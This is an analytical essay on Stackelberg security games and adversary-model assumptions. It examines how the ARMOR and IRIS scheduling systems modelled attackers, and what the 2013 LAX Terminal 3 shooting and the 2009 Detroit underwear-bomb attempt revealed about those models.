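# What Fielded Security Games Revealed About Wrong Adversary Models

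## How a security game describes the attacker

A Stackelberg security game is a mathematical model of a contest between an attacker and a defender who cannot protect every target at once. The defender moves first by choosing the probability that scarce guards, boats or inspectors will be at each target. The attacker learns these probabilities by studying the defender's habits, then picks a target. The game is named after the economist Heinrich von Stackelberg, who in the 1930s modelled a market in which one firm commits to a level of output and a rival responds.

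A defender randomizes because an attacker can learn a fixed timetable and strike in its gaps. More valuable targets should be covered more often, but doing so changes where an attacker who watches the defender wants to strike. The defender uses a security game to work out how often to cover each target, given that response. *Game Theory for Security*, by Tambe, Jain and colleagues, describes software that uses these games to schedule airport checkpoints, air marshals, Coast Guard boats and fare inspectors. The oldest system has been running since 2007. *Stackelberg Security Games*, a survey of the field by Sinha, Fang and colleagues (2018), adds ranger patrols against poachers.

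Each of these schedules depends on an adversary model, a set of assumptions about what the attacker wants, knows and can do, and how he chooses. The software finds the best schedule against the attacker in the model, who may differ from the real one. People who test AI systems by attacking them, or who build safeguards against AI systems that might work against their operators, now have to write adversary models too.

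### Targets, units and payoffs

*Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues, 2014) gives the standard form of a security game. The defender has a list of targets and a smaller number of resources, such as patrol units or dog teams. A pure strategy is one assignment of resources to targets. A mixed strategy is a probability distribution over such assignments, from which the defender draws each day's schedule. A target's coverage probability is the chance that it is protected when an attack comes. If the defender covers targets 1 and 2 on half of all days and targets 2 and 3 on the other half, the coverage probabilities of the three targets are 0.5, 1 and 0.5.

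Scheduling constraints make some sets of coverage probabilities impossible to achieve. For example, an air marshal who flies out must also fly back, so covering one flight means covering another. These constraints affect how far the solution can be trusted.

Each target has four payoffs: one each for the defender and the attacker if the target is protected when attacked, and one each if it is not. The model assumes that protecting the attacked target always helps the defender and hurts the attacker. It also assumes that the payoffs depend only on which target is attacked and whether that target is protected. As Tambe and colleagues put it, a successful attack on one target hurts the defender equally whether or not another target was guarded. This is a simplification, but it means that the expected value of an attack can be calculated from the target's payoffs and the probability that it is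 covered.

Write cₜ for the coverage probability of target t, Rᵃₜ for the attacker's reward if t is unprotected and Pᵃₜ for his penalty if it is protected. Write Rᵈₜ and Pᵈₜ for the defender's payoffs, the reward now belonging to the protected case. The expected utilities, meaning the average payoffs over many repetitions, are:

Attacker: Uᵃₜ = cₜPᵃₜ + (1 − cₜ)Rᵃₜ

Defender: Uᵈₜ = cₜRᵈₜ + (1 − cₜ)Pᵈₜ

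The attacker's and defender's payoffs need not be exact opposites. Korzhyk and colleagues note that an attacker may care about a target's propaganda value or the cost of mounting the attack, while the defender may care little about either.

A game with two targets is enough to show how all this behaves. One patrol unit guards either A or B.

| Target | Attacker, unguarded | Attacker, guarded | Defender, unguarded | Defender, guarded |
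|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | −2 | −10 | 0 |
| B | 4 | −1 | −3 | 0 |

If the unit is at A with probability c, it is at B with probability 1 − c. If the attacker chooses A, on average he gains 8 − 10c and the defender loses 10(1 − c). If he chooses B, on average he gains 5c − 1 and she loses 3c.

### Commitment, best response and ties

Commitment means that the defender fixes c and keeps to it, and the attacker observes it. His best response is to attack the target with the higher expected utility. For any c below 0.6, that target is A, and the defender loses more than 4. For any c above 0.6, it is B, and she loses 3c, which grows as she moves the unit away from B. She therefore wants the lowest c at which he attacks B. At c = 0.6, both targets are worth 2 to him. If he attacks B, she loses 1.8, which is less than she would lose with any other commitment.

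The "if" in that last sentence is a convention with a name. A strong Stackelberg equilibrium is a coverage plan and an attacked target that satisfy three conditions, which Sinha and colleagues state roughly as follows:

1. No other target gives the attacker more against this plan.
2. Among targets that are equally good for him, he attacks the one that is best for the defender.
3. No other plan gives the defender more, when the attacker answers every plan by the same two rules.

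The second condition has a partly technical purpose. It guarantees that an optimal plan exists, although nobody expects a terrorist to break ties in the police's favor. If ties went to A instead, the defender could choose c = 0.601 and lose 1.803, or c = 0.6001 and lose 1.8003, but at c = 0.6 her loss would jump to 4. She could always do slightly better by moving c closer to 0.6, so no plan would be optimal.

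Researchers usually defend the assumption that a tied attacker favors the defender by arguing that she can break the tie in her favor with almost no loss. At c = 0.601 the attacker gets 1.99 at A and 2.005 at B, so he strictly prefers B, and the defender loses only 0.003 by the change. Tambe and colleagues write that the defender can always do this. *On the Inducibility of Stackelberg Equilibrium for Security Games* (Guo, Gan and colleagues, 2018) disproves that claim with a counterexample in which one unit protects four targets and can follow only four set routes. The equilibrium gives the defender an expected loss of one third, assuming that a tied attacker chooses target 2. But every small change to the mix of routes that might make target 2 more attractive makes some other target more attractive still, and the smallest loss she can achieve near the equilibrium plan is two thirds. A quite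 different plan, which splits the time between two of the routes, brings the loss as close to one half as she likes, so the standard solution both understates her loss and gives her a worse plan.

This matters because the optimization produces ties. When one target is less attractive to the attacker than the rest, an efficient plan moves protection from it to other targets, until the ones he might consider are equally good for him. Guo and colleagues call ties a recurring situation in security games and warn that the resulting optimism could lead an agency to buy too few guards or the wrong kind.

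In the two-target game, no routes get in the way, so the small adjustment works on paper, provided the attacker can tell 1.99 from 2.005. If the attacker cannot and tosses a coin, the defender loses 2.9 on average, the midpoint of 4 and 1.8. Rahman, Sayed and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Best Response*, prove a general version: against an attacker who makes even very rare random errors, the equilibrium plan earns the average over the tied targets, not the best of them, as the convention assumes. They measured the difference in simulated computer networks where the defender places decoys among real machines. In one 16-machine network, the equilibrium plan's predicted payoff was −76.92 and its actual payoff was about −77.4. With an older scoring of the same software flaws, the prediction was about −63 and the actual payoff about −80. The size of the error depends on how much the defender's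 payoff varies across the tied targets, and in the two-target game it varies greatly.

### Attackers who make mistakes

Quantal response (QR) replaces the perfect chooser with one who picks better targets more often and worse ones sometimes. Yang, Ordonez and Tambe (2012), in *Computing Optimal Strategy against Quantal Response in Security Games*, use the logit form, in which the probability that the attacker chooses target t is

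qₜ = exp(λUᵃₜ) / Σₛ exp(λUᵃₛ),

where the sum runs over all targets s. The single parameter λ says how rare mistakes are. At λ = 0 every target is equally likely. As λ grows without limit, the attacker becomes a best responder. The value has no meaning apart from the scale of the payoffs, since doubling every payoff has the same effect on him as doubling λ. The defender then maximizes her average utility, weighting each target by qₜ, and she needs no rule for ties because the formula already gives each tied target an equal share.

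At c = 0.6, half of all attacks go to A whatever λ is, and the defender loses 2.9. With λ = 1, she does best at about c = 0.72, where roughly one attack in seven still goes to A and she loses 2.25. She would lose less against either extreme. If the attacker chose wholly at random, she would guard A all the time and lose 1.5, and if he never erred, she would lose 1.8. A planner who assumes a flawless attacker is therefore not planning for the most damaging one. Rahman and colleagues found the same pattern in one of their networks, where the most damaging attacker had a λ of around 0.5.

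QR keeps the idea that the attacker calculates expected utility and only slips in acting on it. Subjective utility quantal response (SUQR) drops that idea. Nguyen, Yang and colleagues (2013), in *Analyzing the Effectiveness of Adversary Modeling in Security Games*, proposed that people weigh the features of a target separately and add them up:

Ûᵃₜ = w₁cₜ + w₂Rᵃₜ + w₃Pᵃₜ, with qₜ = exp(Ûᵃₜ) / Σₛ exp(Ûᵃₛ)

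Coverage is now one of three terms in a weighted sum, along with reward and penalty, rather than a multiplier on the payoffs. Nguyen and colleagues fitted the weights to the choices of 33 people in an online game that simulated airport security and obtained −9.85 for coverage, 0.37 for reward and 0.15 for penalty. With those weights, ten extra percentage points of coverage deter an attacker about as much as 2.7 extra points of reward attract him. The sum makes little sense as a theory of rational choice, because the reward should not matter at a target that is certain to have a guard. Nguyen and colleagues justify it by suggesting that people may choose by simple rules of thumb.

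With these weights in the two-target game, used here only for illustration, the equilibrium plan of c = 0.6 no longer makes the two targets equally attractive to the attacker. About 35 percent of attacks go to A, and the defender loses 2.56. For the same plan and payoffs, QR with any λ predicts that 50 percent of attacks go to A and the defender loses 2.9. The choice between two reasonable accounts of human error thus changes the predicted loss by about a third of a point, in a game where the plan assumed a loss of only 1.8.

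### Five assumptions

Nguyen, Jiang and Tambe (2014), in *Stop the Compartmentalization*, complained that researchers had protected schedules against one kind of error at a time, when a real defender faces several together. They sorted the errors into those about the attacker's payoffs, those about the attacker's rationality, and those about the defender's strategy, since guards may depart from the plan and the attacker may misperceive what they do. A slightly different division is useful for judging deployments. Three assumptions describe the attacker's rationality, surveillance and payoffs. Two more are easy to leave unstated. One is about how many attackers there are and whether they act independently, and the other is about whether the defender carries out the plan.

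A rational attacker is assumed to pick the target with the highest expected utility. QR and SUQR relax this assumption but need data. Other methods need none. Nguyen, Jiang and Tambe describe one that lets the attacker choose any target whose expected utility is within a fixed distance of the best, and a looser one that assumes only that he is never more likely to attack a worse target than a better one. The coin toss that loses the defender 2.9 at c = 0.6 is consistent with rationality, since both targets are worth 2 to the attacker and either is a best response. It breaks only the convention that he settles ties in the defender's favor.

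Under the surveillance assumption, the attacker knows the defender's mixed strategy before he chooses. He has to know, for example, that the unit is at A on 60 percent of days, which takes many days of watching or an inside source. Korzhyk and colleagues point out that an attacker may decide such information is not worth acquiring, particularly where officers work undercover.

They also proved that the strong Stackelberg plan is a Nash equilibrium plan in any game where a unit that can cover a group of targets can also cover just part of the group. This means the plan is still a best choice when both sides move at once and neither sees the other's choice. The Los Angeles airport game meets the condition because each unit covers one target at a time, but the air marshals' game does not, because marshals must fly complete tours.

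The two-target game also meets this condition. If the attacker cannot observe the defender's strategy, the defender should still choose 0.6. The attacker then goes to A with probability 3/13, and the defender loses 2.31 on average, more than the forecast of 1.8.

The result applies to an attacker who cannot see the plan only if he can deduce it. To do that he needs to know the defender's payoffs, a requirement that Korzhyk and colleagues themselves find hard to justify in practice. The result also does not cover an attacker who neither observes the plan nor deduces it. If he goes to A out of habit, the defender loses 4 under the plan, more than twice the loss calculated in the model.

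Even a small error about payoffs can do the same damage. The defender needs the attacker's payoffs to find the equilibrium, whereas an attacker who can see her plan doesn't need hers. Nguyen, Yadav and colleagues (2014), in *Regret-Based Optimization and Preference Elicitation for Stackelberg Security Games with Uncertainty*, observe that equilibrium plans can be extremely sensitive to these numbers. They are also hard to obtain, because experts have to put figures on lives, property and economic damage at each target. Suppose the attacker values an unguarded A at 9, but the defender assumes 8. At c = 0.6, A is now worth 2.4 to him and B is worth 2, so he attacks A and the defender loses 4. A true value of 8.01 would also break the tie and send him to A.

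One standard way to handle uncertainty about the attacker's payoffs is the Bayesian version of the game, which Tambe and colleagues describe. The defender lists several types of attacker, each with its own payoffs, assigns a probability to each type, and plans for the mixture. But someone must then supply those probabilities, and Nguyen, Yadav and colleagues think that in counter-terrorism they can be nearly as hard to assess as the payoffs.

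The basic game has one attacker who strikes once, at one target. Suppose instead that he can strike both targets at the same time, or that two attackers agree to take one each. At c = 0.6, each target is worth 2 to the attacker, so both attacks go ahead and the defender loses 5.8. The remedy also differs from the others. The defender should raise c to just over 0.8, which makes A worth less than nothing to the attacker. He then leaves it alone, and her loss falls to about 2.4. Korzhyk and colleagues found that their reassuring result fails in many games once the attacker can hit several targets. In *CAPTURE*, a work on predicting poaching, Nguyen, Sinha and colleagues raise a related point about SUQR as ranger patrols first used it. That model assumed that the number of poachers was known and that their actions in one period were unrelated to their actions in the previous one.

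Execution uncertainty is the chance that the guards do not do what the schedule says. Suppose traffic or a call elsewhere keeps the unit from reaching A on one in ten of the days it is assigned there. True coverage at A is then 0.54. An attacker who read the plan would see a tie, but one who watched the road would see that A is worth 2.6 and attack it, and the defender would lose 4.6. Good surveillance makes matters worse here because the attacker knows the actual coverage better than the planner does. *Risk-Averse Strategies for Security Games with Execution and Observational Uncertainty* shows that earlier solution methods perform poorly under this kind of noise. It offers an algorithm, RECON, that looks for the plan with the best worst case when both execution and observation may be off by set amounts.

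### What a hedge can repair

A defender who doubts the model can reduce her risk by moving away from the tie. At c = 0.65, the attacker of the original model gets 1.5 at A and 2.25 at B, so he goes to B. The defender loses 1.95, which is 0.15 more than at equilibrium, but this protects her against several kinds of error in the model. The attacker still goes to B if he values A at 9, and would switch to A only if he valued it above 10. He also still goes to B if he is content with any target within half a point of his best.

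The defender can also choose a hedge more systematically. A maximin strategy gives her the best result she can guarantee, whatever the attacker does. In the two-target game, that strategy is c = 10/13, or about 0.77, where she loses 2.31 whichever target he attacks. A minimax regret strategy minimizes the largest gap, over all the payoffs the attacker might have, between her result and the best she could have achieved had she known those payoffs.

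Nguyen, Yadav and colleagues show how much maximin and minimax regret can differ in a game with three targets and one unit, where the defender knows the attacker's payoffs only as wide ranges. At one target, an attack gives her −6 if the unit is there and −7 if it is not. Maximin always puts the unit at that target because her worst possible outcome is there. In the worst case, this plan gives her 11 points less than she could have got with full knowledge of the payoffs. Minimax regret spreads the unit over all three targets, with probabilities of 0.34, 0.44 and 0.22, and falls at most 6.2 points short. The usual complaint about maximin is that it protects against disaster even where protection achieves next to nothing.

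In the two-target game maximin behaves better. The table gives the defender's expected loss under three plans.

| What the attacker or the patrol is really like | c = 0.60 | c = 0.65 | c ≈ 0.77 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model correct, tie goes to B | 1.80 | 1.95 | 2.31 |
| Tie splits evenly | 2.90 | 1.95 | 2.31 |
| Quantal response, λ = 1 | 2.90 | 2.45 | 2.31 |
| Attacker values A at 9 | 4.00 | 1.95 | 2.31 |
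| Attacker goes to A from habit | 4.00 | 3.50 | 2.31 |
| Patrol misses one in ten trips to A | 4.60 | 1.95 | 2.31 |
| Attacker strikes both targets | 5.80 | 5.45 | 4.62 |

Under the equilibrium plan, the defender loses as much to an attacker who values A at 9 as to one who goes there from habit. Both attack A every time, so an agency that only counted attacks could not tell them apart. The small hedge works against the first attacker, who responds to coverage and is deterred by a little more of it. It barely reduces the loss from the habitual attacker, which is still 3.5, because extra coverage helps only on the additional days when the unit happens to be at A. To choose the right hedge, the defender has to know why the model failed.

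Hedging against a wrong attacker model can also lower the defender's score when the model was right. Rahman and colleagues fixed one plan, computed for a quantal response attacker with λ = 2, and ran it against eighteen simulated attackers, most of whom chose by some other rule. It beat the strong Stackelberg plan against twelve of them, by as much as 1.08 points where the attacker broke near-ties against the defender. It lost against four, by between 0.12 and 0.24 points. Those four attackers put most or all of their weight on a single best target, which is close to what the strong Stackelberg plan assumes. The losses were small for the protection gained, though simulations test only the kinds of attacker their designers think to include.

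The last column of the table has the same value in every row except the final one. Maximin's guarantee holds whichever target the attacker chooses, as long as there is one attacker who hits one target and the patrol follows its schedule. Two simultaneous attacks double the loss. If the patrol misses one trip in ten and the attacker goes to A from habit, the loss rises from the guaranteed 2.31 to 3.08.

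## Checkpoints and dog patrols at Los Angeles airport

In April 2007 the police at Los Angeles International Airport (LAX) took two scheduling problems to a research group at the University of Southern California. They had too few officers to run checkpoints all day on all six roads into the airport, and too few bomb-detection dogs for its eight terminals. Milind Tambe, the group's leader, told Lo in *Game theory at Los Angeles Airport* that the police most feared a vehicle bomb and wanted to defeat any surveillance that might come before it.

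The group developed ARMOR (Assistant for Randomized Monitoring Over Routes), a program that solves a Stackelberg security game and draws a schedule from the solution. The police began using it for checkpoints in August 2007 and for dog teams that November. Officials judged the six-month checkpoint trial a success in February 2008 and moved the program into routine use, according to *Police behaving predictably*.

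### What the police told the program

*Deployed ARMOR Protection* (Pita, Jain and colleagues, 2008) describes how the police's problem was modeled as a game. The targets are the inbound roads for checkpoints and the terminals for dog patrols. Officers enter how many checkpoints or dog teams they have, how long each time slot lasts and how many days they need to schedule. The program then solves a separate game for each slot.

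The payoffs for each road depend on the type of attacker, the damage he could do by entering that way, and the chance that a checkpoint there would catch him, which falls as traffic rises. Entering new payoffs for every hour would have taken officers far too long. According to *Software Assistants for Randomized Patrol Planning for the LAX Airport Police* (Jain, Tsai and colleagues, 2010), police experts instead supplied formulas that calculate payoffs from conditions such as passenger loads, the cost of the infrastructure and the publicity an attacker would gain. The formulas are confidential. Jain and colleagues write that attackers would ideally have supplied their own payoffs. Since that was impossible, the police experts who supplied the defender's payoffs also estimated the attackers', using intelligence information.

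Pita and colleagues note that even a captured attacker may benefit from publicity, but the payoff table still listed capture as a large loss for him.

ARMOR uses the Bayesian version of the game, with several types of attacker. If type k has probability pₖ, and tₖ is the target that type k likes best under the police's plan, the program looks for the plan that maximizes

Σₖ pₖUᵈₖ(tₖ),

the police's expected payoff averaged over the types. Pita and colleagues give the example of a well-financed terrorist with a probability of 20 percent and an amateur with a probability of 80 percent. For the dog patrols the police asked for four types. The largest of those games gave the police 784 possible actions and gave each attacker eight: one for each of seven terminals, and one for staying away.

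Every attacker type knows the police's mixed strategy before he chooses, but not the schedule drawn for that day. ARMOR's supporters believed this was true of real terrorists. A member of the university's homeland security research center told HSToday (2008) that attackers depend on knowing how a target is protected, and asked, "why would an attacker risk failure?" In his view, few targets were "musts" for terrorists. If attackers already know the odds, publicity does no harm, and the police let television stations and newspapers cover the system.

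Officers could override a schedule by forcing or forbidding a checkpoint at a given time. Pita and colleagues show that a single override can undo the randomization. Suppose the police have two checkpoints for roads A, B and C, and the best plan puts them on A and B 70 percent of the time, on A and C 15 percent, and on B and C 15 percent. If an officer forbids a checkpoint on C, the checkpoints must always go on A and B, which makes the schedule predictable. The program displays a warning in such cases but leaves the decision to the officer. Jain and colleagues report that in practice officers did not change the schedules. They did object to the first dog schedules, which dictated each patrol in detail, and the designers replaced them with looser ones. The looser schedules were easier to accept, but they made actual coverage depend partly on choices that the model did not include.

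### How the designers judged it

*A Framework for Evaluating Deployed Security Systems* (Taylor, Kiekintveld and colleagues, 2010) compares ways to test whether a system like ARMOR works. The tests include mathematical analysis, simulation, laboratory studies, field data, expert reviews and live exercises, and they differ in accuracy, cost and what they can measure. An airport wants fewer attacks and less damage at a reasonable price, but attacks are rare and partly invisible. Evaluators therefore mostly have to use substitute measures, such as the number of attacks stopped or the cost of planning an attack.

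ARMOR did well on mathematical tests, which are easy to run. In four dog-patrol games, Jain and colleagues found that three teams on a game-theoretic schedule gave the police an average payoff of 1.11, while six teams placed uniformly at random gave them −1.47. But the schedule and the scores were computed from the same payoff table, so this test could not have revealed errors in the table.

Sensitivity tests go a little further because they change the table. Pita and colleagues varied the mix of two attacker types and found that the schedule barely changed as long as each type made up at least 10 percent of the mix. Taylor and colleagues quadrupled the police's penalty for a successful attack. The plans for one and three checkpoints stayed the same, and the plan for two changed slightly.

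The second result is less reassuring than it looks. In the two-target game of the previous section, multiplying the defender's losses by four would also leave the best plan at c = 0.6, because the attacker's payoffs determine where he switches targets. But a small error about the attacker's payoffs more than doubled the defender's loss, and these were the payoffs the LAX police knew least about. Taylor and colleagues concede that arbitrary changes in payoffs can change the best schedule arbitrarily.

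They also tested the convention that an attacker who is indifferent between targets chooses the one that is best for the defender. In the dog-patrol game, it made little difference whether he broke ties in the police's favor, at random or against them, so the problem Guo and colleagues found with this convention seems not to have mattered much at LAX. ARMOR's schedules also beat uniform ones when paid volunteers played the attacker in a laboratory.

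In January 2009 officers at the checkpoints found firearms in seven stops, one of which turned up 16 handguns, four rifles, a pistol and an assault rifle. Jain and colleagues counted four drug offenses in the 15 months before ARMOR and 30 in 2008. Taylor and colleagues inferred from the gun finds that the checkpoints were catching potential attackers at a high rate, but they also noted that nobody knows how many weapons got past, and the rate can't be calculated without that number. The police had also run only one checkpoint a day before ARMOR. A larger budget later paid for several, and more checkpoints will find more guns wherever they are placed. A driver with a pistol in his car is also not necessarily the attacker in the model, who has studied the checkpoints and picked his road accordingly. Pita and colleagues themselves warned that the arrests did not show the schedule was responsible.

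Years without an attack are no better as evidence, because attacks on any one airport are so rare that such a gap is likely under almost any schedule. Counting the attacks that ARMOR deterred would require knowing how many people would have tried without it. Taylor and colleagues call it impractical at best and unethical at worst to switch the system on and off and compare the results. Jain and colleagues add that attackers respond to what they have seen over a long period, so a security plan that kept changing would produce different behavior from one that stayed in place.

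The remaining evidence was expert opinion, which was very favorable. James Butts, who directed the airport police, said ARMOR "makes travelers safer". Erroll Southers, an assistant chief, told a congressional committee that the airport was safer than 18 months earlier, partly because of ARMOR. A team of Israeli specialists called ARMOR a key part of the airport's defenses. Jain and colleagues thought the police's continued use of it was perhaps the most conclusive evidence. Continued use does show that ARMOR saved work and that officers trusted the results. But this evidence is a weak check on the payoffs, because much of the praise came from the agency whose experts had supplied them.

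A red team (people assigned to play the attacker) might have picked a target that the table left out. Taylor and colleagues suggested having security experts plan or simulate attacks on the airport, but noted that this would be expensive and need the airport's approval, and that live exercises endanger the security staff.

### The shooting in Terminal 3

At about 9:18 on the morning of 1 November 2013, Paul Ciancia, 23, walked into Terminal 3 with a semiautomatic rifle hidden in his luggage. At the foot of an escalator he shot Gerardo Hernandez, an unarmed officer of the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which screens passengers. He started up the escalator, came back and shot Hernandez again. Then he went up through the screening area and into the concourse, wounding two more TSA officers and a passenger. Airport police shot him and had him in custody by about 9:25. *Active Shooter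 Incident and Resulting Airport Disruption* (2014), the official review by Los Angeles World Airports, contains this account.

The gunman almost certainly meant to kill TSA employees. In a handwritten letter, he said he had decided to kill several of them and wanted to "instill fear in your traitorous minds", according to the Los Angeles Times' *LAX shooting* (2013). He admitted in a plea agreement that during the attack he asked passengers he passed whether they were TSA and left them alone when they said no, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *California Man Sentenced to Life Plus 60 Years for 2013 Shooting Spree*.

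What he knew about the police is much less clear. The Department of Justice says he bought the rifle, 500 rounds and ten magazines in early 2013 and, on the morning of the attack, altered two pieces of luggage to hide the gun. The department does not mention any surveillance of officers or checkpoints.

The police had changed how they guarded the screening areas only months earlier. Armed officers used to stand at a podium beside each area, but an internal memo from April 2013 let them roam their terminal if they could reach the screening area within three minutes. The change was meant to make them less predictable, the Associated Press reported in HeraldNet's *LAX killing came while armed cops were away*. The airport police union, in LAAPOA (2016), dates the change to June.

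When the shooting began, both officers assigned to Terminal 3 were outside it. One was on a bathroom break at or near the next terminal, and the other was in a vehicle on the way to a meal. Neither had told a dispatcher, although the rules required it. Their chief, Patrick Gannon, said they reached the scene as quickly as anyone else. LAist noted that the official review did not mention the absent officers or the new policy.

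The review does describe random patrols by officers and dog teams, and random vehicle checkpoints, several of which were operating that morning. A friend had driven Ciancia to the terminal, according to the Hawaii Tribune-Herald, and the reviewers thought he might have come through one of the checkpoints. If so, the officers there neither deterred nor detected him.

It is uncertain whether ARMOR had placed those checkpoints. About a year before the shooting, and five years after ARMOR's introduction, Tambe told Lo that it was still in operation and that his group was about to meet the airport to discuss improvements. The review describes the random measures but does not name the software behind them. In any case, ARMOR was meant to schedule road checkpoints and dogs, while the officers near the screening areas worked under the roaming policy. Southers, who had praised ARMOR to Congress, blamed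 that policy and the officers' absence, not ARMOR, for giving Ciancia a soft target.

### What one attack says about a payoff table

ARMOR models an attacker who chooses among roads and terminals and cares about damage, crowds and publicity. Ciancia chose his targets by who they were. He wanted to attack TSA officers and had no interest in passengers, whose numbers affect a terminal's value in the police's formulas. He could have found officers at any screening area, so the differences between terminals may hardly have mattered to him.

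Capture may not have mattered much to him either. In a second Los Angeles Times story, also headed *LAX shooting*, a law enforcement official compared his letter to a suicide note. Indifference to capture raises the coverage needed to deter an attacker. Jain and colleagues illustrate their model with an attacker who gains 30 at an unprotected target and loses 10 at a protected one. If staying home is worth 0 to him, any coverage above 75 percent keeps him away, but if he loses nothing by being caught, he attacks at any coverage short of 100 percent.

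The mathematics can represent such a person. Taylor and colleagues suggest that an attacker determined to attack at any cost should get a large negative payoff for staying home, and Jain and colleagues explain how the police could add a new attacker type when intelligence pointed to one. But adding a type would not have been enough, because the new attacker would still have to choose from a list of roads and terminals, which had no entry for a TSA officer at the foot of an escalator.

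Like ARMOR, the roaming policy relied on the assumption that an attacker watches the police and picks his moment. Unpredictable posting helps against such an attacker. If Ciancia didn't watch the police, the only thing that mattered was how often an armed officer stood near the place he attacked, and roaming probably made that less frequent. He would then have resembled the attacker in the two-target game who goes to A out of habit.

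A posted officer might not have saved Hernandez, who was below the screening area when Ciancia shot him. The union's president, Marshall McClain, said in the Los Angeles Times' *LAX shooting sparks debate on security, arming TSA agents* that it was unclear whether an officer at the site could have prevented the attack. By 2016 the union described the removal of the posts as a security gap that the shooting had exposed. The TSA asked for more armed police at busy ticket counters and screening areas during peak hours, according to an account of a 2014 hearing published by Congresswoman Maxine Waters's office.

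One attack is enough to show that the payoff table was incomplete if the police had given no weight to an attacker who hunts particular staff. Outsiders cannot tell whether the police had left out such an attacker, because the attacker types they actually used are secret. The "amateur" type in the published examples fits Ciancia's means but captures little of his aims.

One case is much weaker evidence about how common such attackers are. Suppose one planner thinks they make up 5 percent of attackers and another thinks 20 percent. An attack of this kind is four times as likely if the second planner is right, so it supports her estimate, but not strongly. Los Angeles World Airports warned against using the incident alone as a benchmark for security, because other attacks could be more aggressive and lethal. It recommended that the police have a red team assess their random measures before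 changing them.

Even when every assumption in the two-target game is correct, the attacker goes to B and finds it unguarded on 60 percent of days, so the success of an attack is not in itself evidence against a schedule. Ciancia's choice of victims is more informative than his success because it reveals something about his payoffs.

### The schedules that ARMOR replaced

In the lecture slides *Game Theory and Security*, Tambe (2022) describes the designers' aim as raising attackers' costs and uncertainty, not providing "100% security". He considers human schedulers or simple random schedules the relevant comparison.

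ARMOR looks good by that standard. The airport police told Taylor and colleagues that they used to keep one checkpoint in place for a whole day and move it through a fixed sequence, which then repeated. Officers told Jain and colleagues that they had added random variations to the cycle, but in the old schedules no checkpoint ever appeared in the same place two days running. Anyone who noticed this pattern could drive in on the road that the police had checked the day before.

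Jain and colleagues simulated an attacker who watched for up to 100 days and could spot simple patterns of this kind. When the police had one checkpoint to place among five roads, the game-theoretic schedule gave them a better average payoff than a plain cycle or a random schedule that never repeated a road on consecutive days.

This is a fair defense of the decision to adopt ARMOR, since the police had to put their checkpoints somewhere and the old rota was worse against anyone who watched it. But it does little to support the adversary model, because the simulated attacker watched the checkpoints and the program was given what each target was worth to him. There would be little reason to expect a large difference between the old rota and the new one against a gunman who had not studied the checkpoints.

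The result also depends on which alternatives are compared. Taylor and colleagues expected that ARMOR would later be compared with more sophisticated methods than hand-made and uniform schedules, and that the choice might then be less clear-cut. A maximin schedule would be a useful comparison because it needs no estimate of what the attacker wants. If it did about as well as ARMOR against a wide range of attackers, the police's estimates of attackers' payoffs would have added little.

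## Air marshals and airport screening

The Federal Air Marshal Service, which puts undercover officers on flights into and out of the United States, had the same problem as the Los Angeles airport police on a much larger scale. The group that developed ARMOR wrote a second program for the service, IRIS (Intelligent Randomization In Scheduling), which it began using on international flights in October 2009. Less than three months later, a passenger tried to blow up an international flight to Detroit. He then told the FBI how he had picked the flight, which gave planners rare direct evidence of how an attacker chose a target.

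### Thousands of flights to rank

The attacker in IRIS chooses one flight and, as at Los Angeles, knows the coverage probabilities but not the day's schedule. Tsai, Rathi and colleagues argue in *IRIS* that motivated attackers will try to observe patrol patterns and exploit them. Jain and colleagues write that the service was concerned about insiders as well as surveillance.

The assumption that attackers can observe the plan is stronger for air marshals than it was at Los Angeles, where anyone could see a checkpoint from the road. To learn how often marshals fly a route, an attacker would have to take it many times and recognize officers who are trying to look like passengers, or find an informant. The service also can't rely on Korzhyk and colleagues' result about attackers who can't observe the plan, because that result does not cover the marshals' game.

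The payoffs depend on features of each flight. Tsai and colleagues mention that some planes are overbooked while others fly empty to pick up passengers elsewhere, that some routes cross densely populated areas, and that a special event can make a flight riskier for a time. The exact calculation is confidential. In one test with a week of real flights, rating each of the 2,571 flights separately would have taken 10,284 numbers, four per flight. Officers instead rated the features, which took 114 numbers, and the program combined these into a value for each flight. They could still change the value of a single flight but, according to Jain and colleagues, rarely needed to. This saved work, but if attackers do not care about one of the features, the program misjudges every flight on which that feature counts.

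Jain and colleagues compared IRIS with a schedule that spread marshals evenly over the flights of one region. The even schedule earned 81 percent of IRIS's score. The flights were real, but the payoffs were invented, and the same payoffs were used to compute both IRIS's schedule and the scores, as in the ARMOR simulations. The service also carried out its own evaluation, but told the researchers only that IRIS met its requirements. Tambe and colleagues reported in 2012 that the program was still in use.

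### The flight to Detroit

On 25 December 2009, Umar Farouk Abdulmutallab, a 23-year-old Nigerian, tried to detonate a bomb in his underwear on Northwest Airlines Flight 253 from Amsterdam. The bomb caught fire instead of exploding, and the crew restrained him, according to the White House (2010) summary of its review.

In the *Government's Sentencing Memorandum* (2012), U.S. prosecutors wrote that Anwar al-Awlaki, the al-Qaeda cleric who approved Abdulmutallab's mission, required only that the plane belong to a U.S. airline and that the attack happen over U.S. soil. Abdulmutallab could pick the flight and the date.

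The memorandum does not explain how he picked them. While he was awaiting trial, the Associated Press reported that he had considered Houston and Chicago but found the tickets too expensive, and that he paid $2,831 in cash for a round trip from Nigeria. The story, which ran as CBS News' *Christmas bomber chose Detroit for cheap flight*, relied on unnamed officials and another unnamed person who knew the case. The New York Times later obtained the FBI's summaries of its interviews with him. According to the Times story, as reprinted by Asharq Al-Awsat, he told the FBI that Detroit and the date were random decisions dictated by ticket prices and flight schedules.

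These two accounts may not be independent, since the officials could have been repeating what he told the FBI. He was also inconsistent about his motives. In court he said he had acted in retaliation against the United States, but he had told the FBI that he did not specifically target the country and would have gone wherever he was directed. Simon Perry, a criminologist who assessed him for the Department of Justice, noted the contradiction in a report attached to the memorandum. Still, he had no obvious reason to lie about the fare.

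IRIS had the right kind of target on its list, whereas the published ARMOR examples did not include the kind that the Terminal 3 gunman chose. The problem with IRIS was its payoffs. The features its designers mention publicly do not include ticket price, but they do include the city below the plane, which seems to have mattered little to the attacker on the plane.

His choice of a cheap flight made sense if any U.S. airliner over U.S. soil would do. Perry argued more generally that suicide bombers weigh what they expect to lose and gain, including religious rewards. A security game can account for this by subtracting the cost of an attack from its value, if someone thinks to include that cost.

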